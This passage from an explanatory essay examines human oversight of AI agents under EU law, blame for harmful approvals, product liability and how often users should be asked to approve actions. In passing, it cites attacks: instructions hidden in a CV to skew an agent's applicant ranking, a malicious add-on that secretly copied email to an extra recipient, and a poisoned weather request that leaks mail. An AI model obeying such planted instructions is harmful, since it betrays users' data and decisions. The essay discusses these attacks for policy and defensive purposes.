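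The Act also requires a deployer, meaning a company or other body that uses the system, to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Support could include enough time, though the text doesn't mention it.

Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. It requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but people can know about the bias and still defer to the system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses empirical evaluations of how well oversight works. To test oversight of an agent, evaluators could plant harmful requests among ordinary ones and count how many of each the overseer refuses.

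For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. If each independently caught 60% of false matches, together they would catch 84% (1 − 0.4²). The second person would add nothing if both deferred to the system in the same cases.

An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to the official text on EUR-Lex, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement as examples of Annex III uses.

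Most consumer decisions about add-ons will remain outside Article 14 even then, because an assistant that reads email and checks the weather is not normally a high-risk system. The definition of a deployer on the European Commission's *Article 3* page also excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. This spares home users duties they couldn't perform, but it also means nobody has to provide a trained overseer for them. The Act's rule on AI literacy doesn't cover home users either, because it concerns staff and others who operate AI on a company's behalf. Under the amended version on EUR-Lex, companies must support these people's AI literacy but needn't guarantee any particular level.

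The rules could well cover an employer whose recruiters use an agent to rank job applicants. But if an applicant hid instructions in a CV, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues, even a competent overseer with full authority to reject the ranking would need software to reveal the instructions.

### Who takes the blame for a harmful click

When an approval goes wrong, the person who clicked is the easiest to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares people in this position to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. They take the blame for a failure they had limited power to prevent, while the technology's reputation stays intact.

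During the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators shut off pumps that should have been cooling the reactor. The control room did not directly display the level of cooling water in a crucial tank, although the automatic system had that information. The operators had to infer the level from another tank, which misled them. Newspapers reported human error as the main cause. Users of postmark-mcp were in a similar position to the operators, because no prompt would have shown them the secret extra recipient.

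Companies and officials can also encourage this kind of blame. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that its backup driver might face charges. Uber's software had disabled the car's own safety features, which would probably have braked in time. Green describes a similar response after Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match. All three companies behind the system blamed the people who used it.

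Elish was writing about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability, and she accepted that the operators' actions had contributed to the accidents. But people who believe they are at fault may not pursue a legal claim even when they have one. For example, someone who ticked "I understand and want to continue" before losing their files might never complain.

New product liability rules in Europe will make it harder to leave the loss with the user. They apply to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026). As the European Parliament summarises the rules, "product" now includes software, and online platforms can be liable for defective products sold through them. DataGuidance reports that software developers, including those who make AI systems, count as manufacturers.

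Under the directive, a manufacturer can't use contract terms to exclude its liability to an injured person, so a ticked box alone doesn't decide who pays. But a court can reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's own fault contributed to the damage. The court might have to decide whether approving a routine-looking prompt was careless, and evidence that most people approve such prompts would help the user. The directive covers the destruction of personal files but not a breach of privacy by itself, so someone whose weather server copied their email would need to claim under another law, such as data protection law.

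The EU's Cyber Resilience Act deals with security before anyone suffers a loss. It covers software and hardware that connect, directly or indirectly, to another device or network (McCann FitzGerald, *Cyber Resilience Act*). Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and any flaws that attackers are exploiting (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026), even in products they no longer support (Addleshaw Goddard, *CRA reporting obligations*). The Act's wider requirements, including secure design, apply in full from 11 December 2027 (European Commission, *Cyber Resilience Act implementation*).

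Both laws put pressure on companies that courts and regulators can reach. They do much less about an anonymous publisher who uploads malware, and they largely exempt free software that volunteers publish outside any business, including many add-ons. A host maker or a commercial directory is easier to hold accountable and can do more than a user to keep a bad add-on out.

### How much to leave to the user

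One response is to ask people to approve only a few actions that have serious consequences and that they can understand. In Anthropic's study, only 0.8% of actions by agents using its public API, which other companies use to build on its models, appeared irreversible. An agent that asked only about those would interrupt its user eight times in 1,000 actions. Hossain and colleagues' participants took 33 seconds over the clearest prompt. At that rate, eight approvals would take less than five minutes, while 1,000 would take more than nine hours.

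Showing users fewer prompts could also raise the share that are harmful. If one action in 1,000 were harmful and it was among those eight, the user would be looking for one bad request in eight. That should reduce the prevalence effect, though this kind of filtering didn't help Yan's participants. The harmful action might also not be among the eight, because the 0.8% is Claude's own estimate from limited context and a poisoned weather request looks like a harmless lookup, even though the user can't get the leaked email back. Software would have to stop such attacks without the user's help.

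The main objection is that the host maker then decides which actions deserve a prompt, and it profits when agents finish more work with fewer stops. Even Green, who criticized human oversight, did not want governments to rely on algorithms alone. But a weary user clicking "allow" is a poor check on a vendor, because the click provides no information about how many attacks the vendor's software misses. Independent tests and published error rates would be a better check. Users could still control what the agent may access, with permissions they can withdraw and a record of what it did. Michael and Roesner looked for a way to withdraw folder access from old Claude Cowork sessions and found none. Adding one would give people more control than another prompt would.

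The loss of skill is harder to dismiss. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to two relatively junior pilots who had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbuses. One pulled the nose up when he needed to lower it, and all 228 people on board died. Elish reports that loss of skill may have been a major cause, though the controls also prevented each pilot from feeling what the other was doing. She also notes that automation has made flying significantly safer overall.

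Auto mode similarly returns decisions to the user after repeated blocks, when the user may not have judged a command for weeks. Most laypeople could never read commands, so they have less skill to lose than a pilot or a programmer. They could still lose track of which accounts they have connected and what the agent normally does with them. Constant prompts don't seem to keep people sharp either, judging by how Anthropic's testers did late in their sessions. If a host hands difficult cases back to its users, occasional practice on such cases, as in the simulator Li and colleagues propose, would probably prepare them better than approving routine commands all day.
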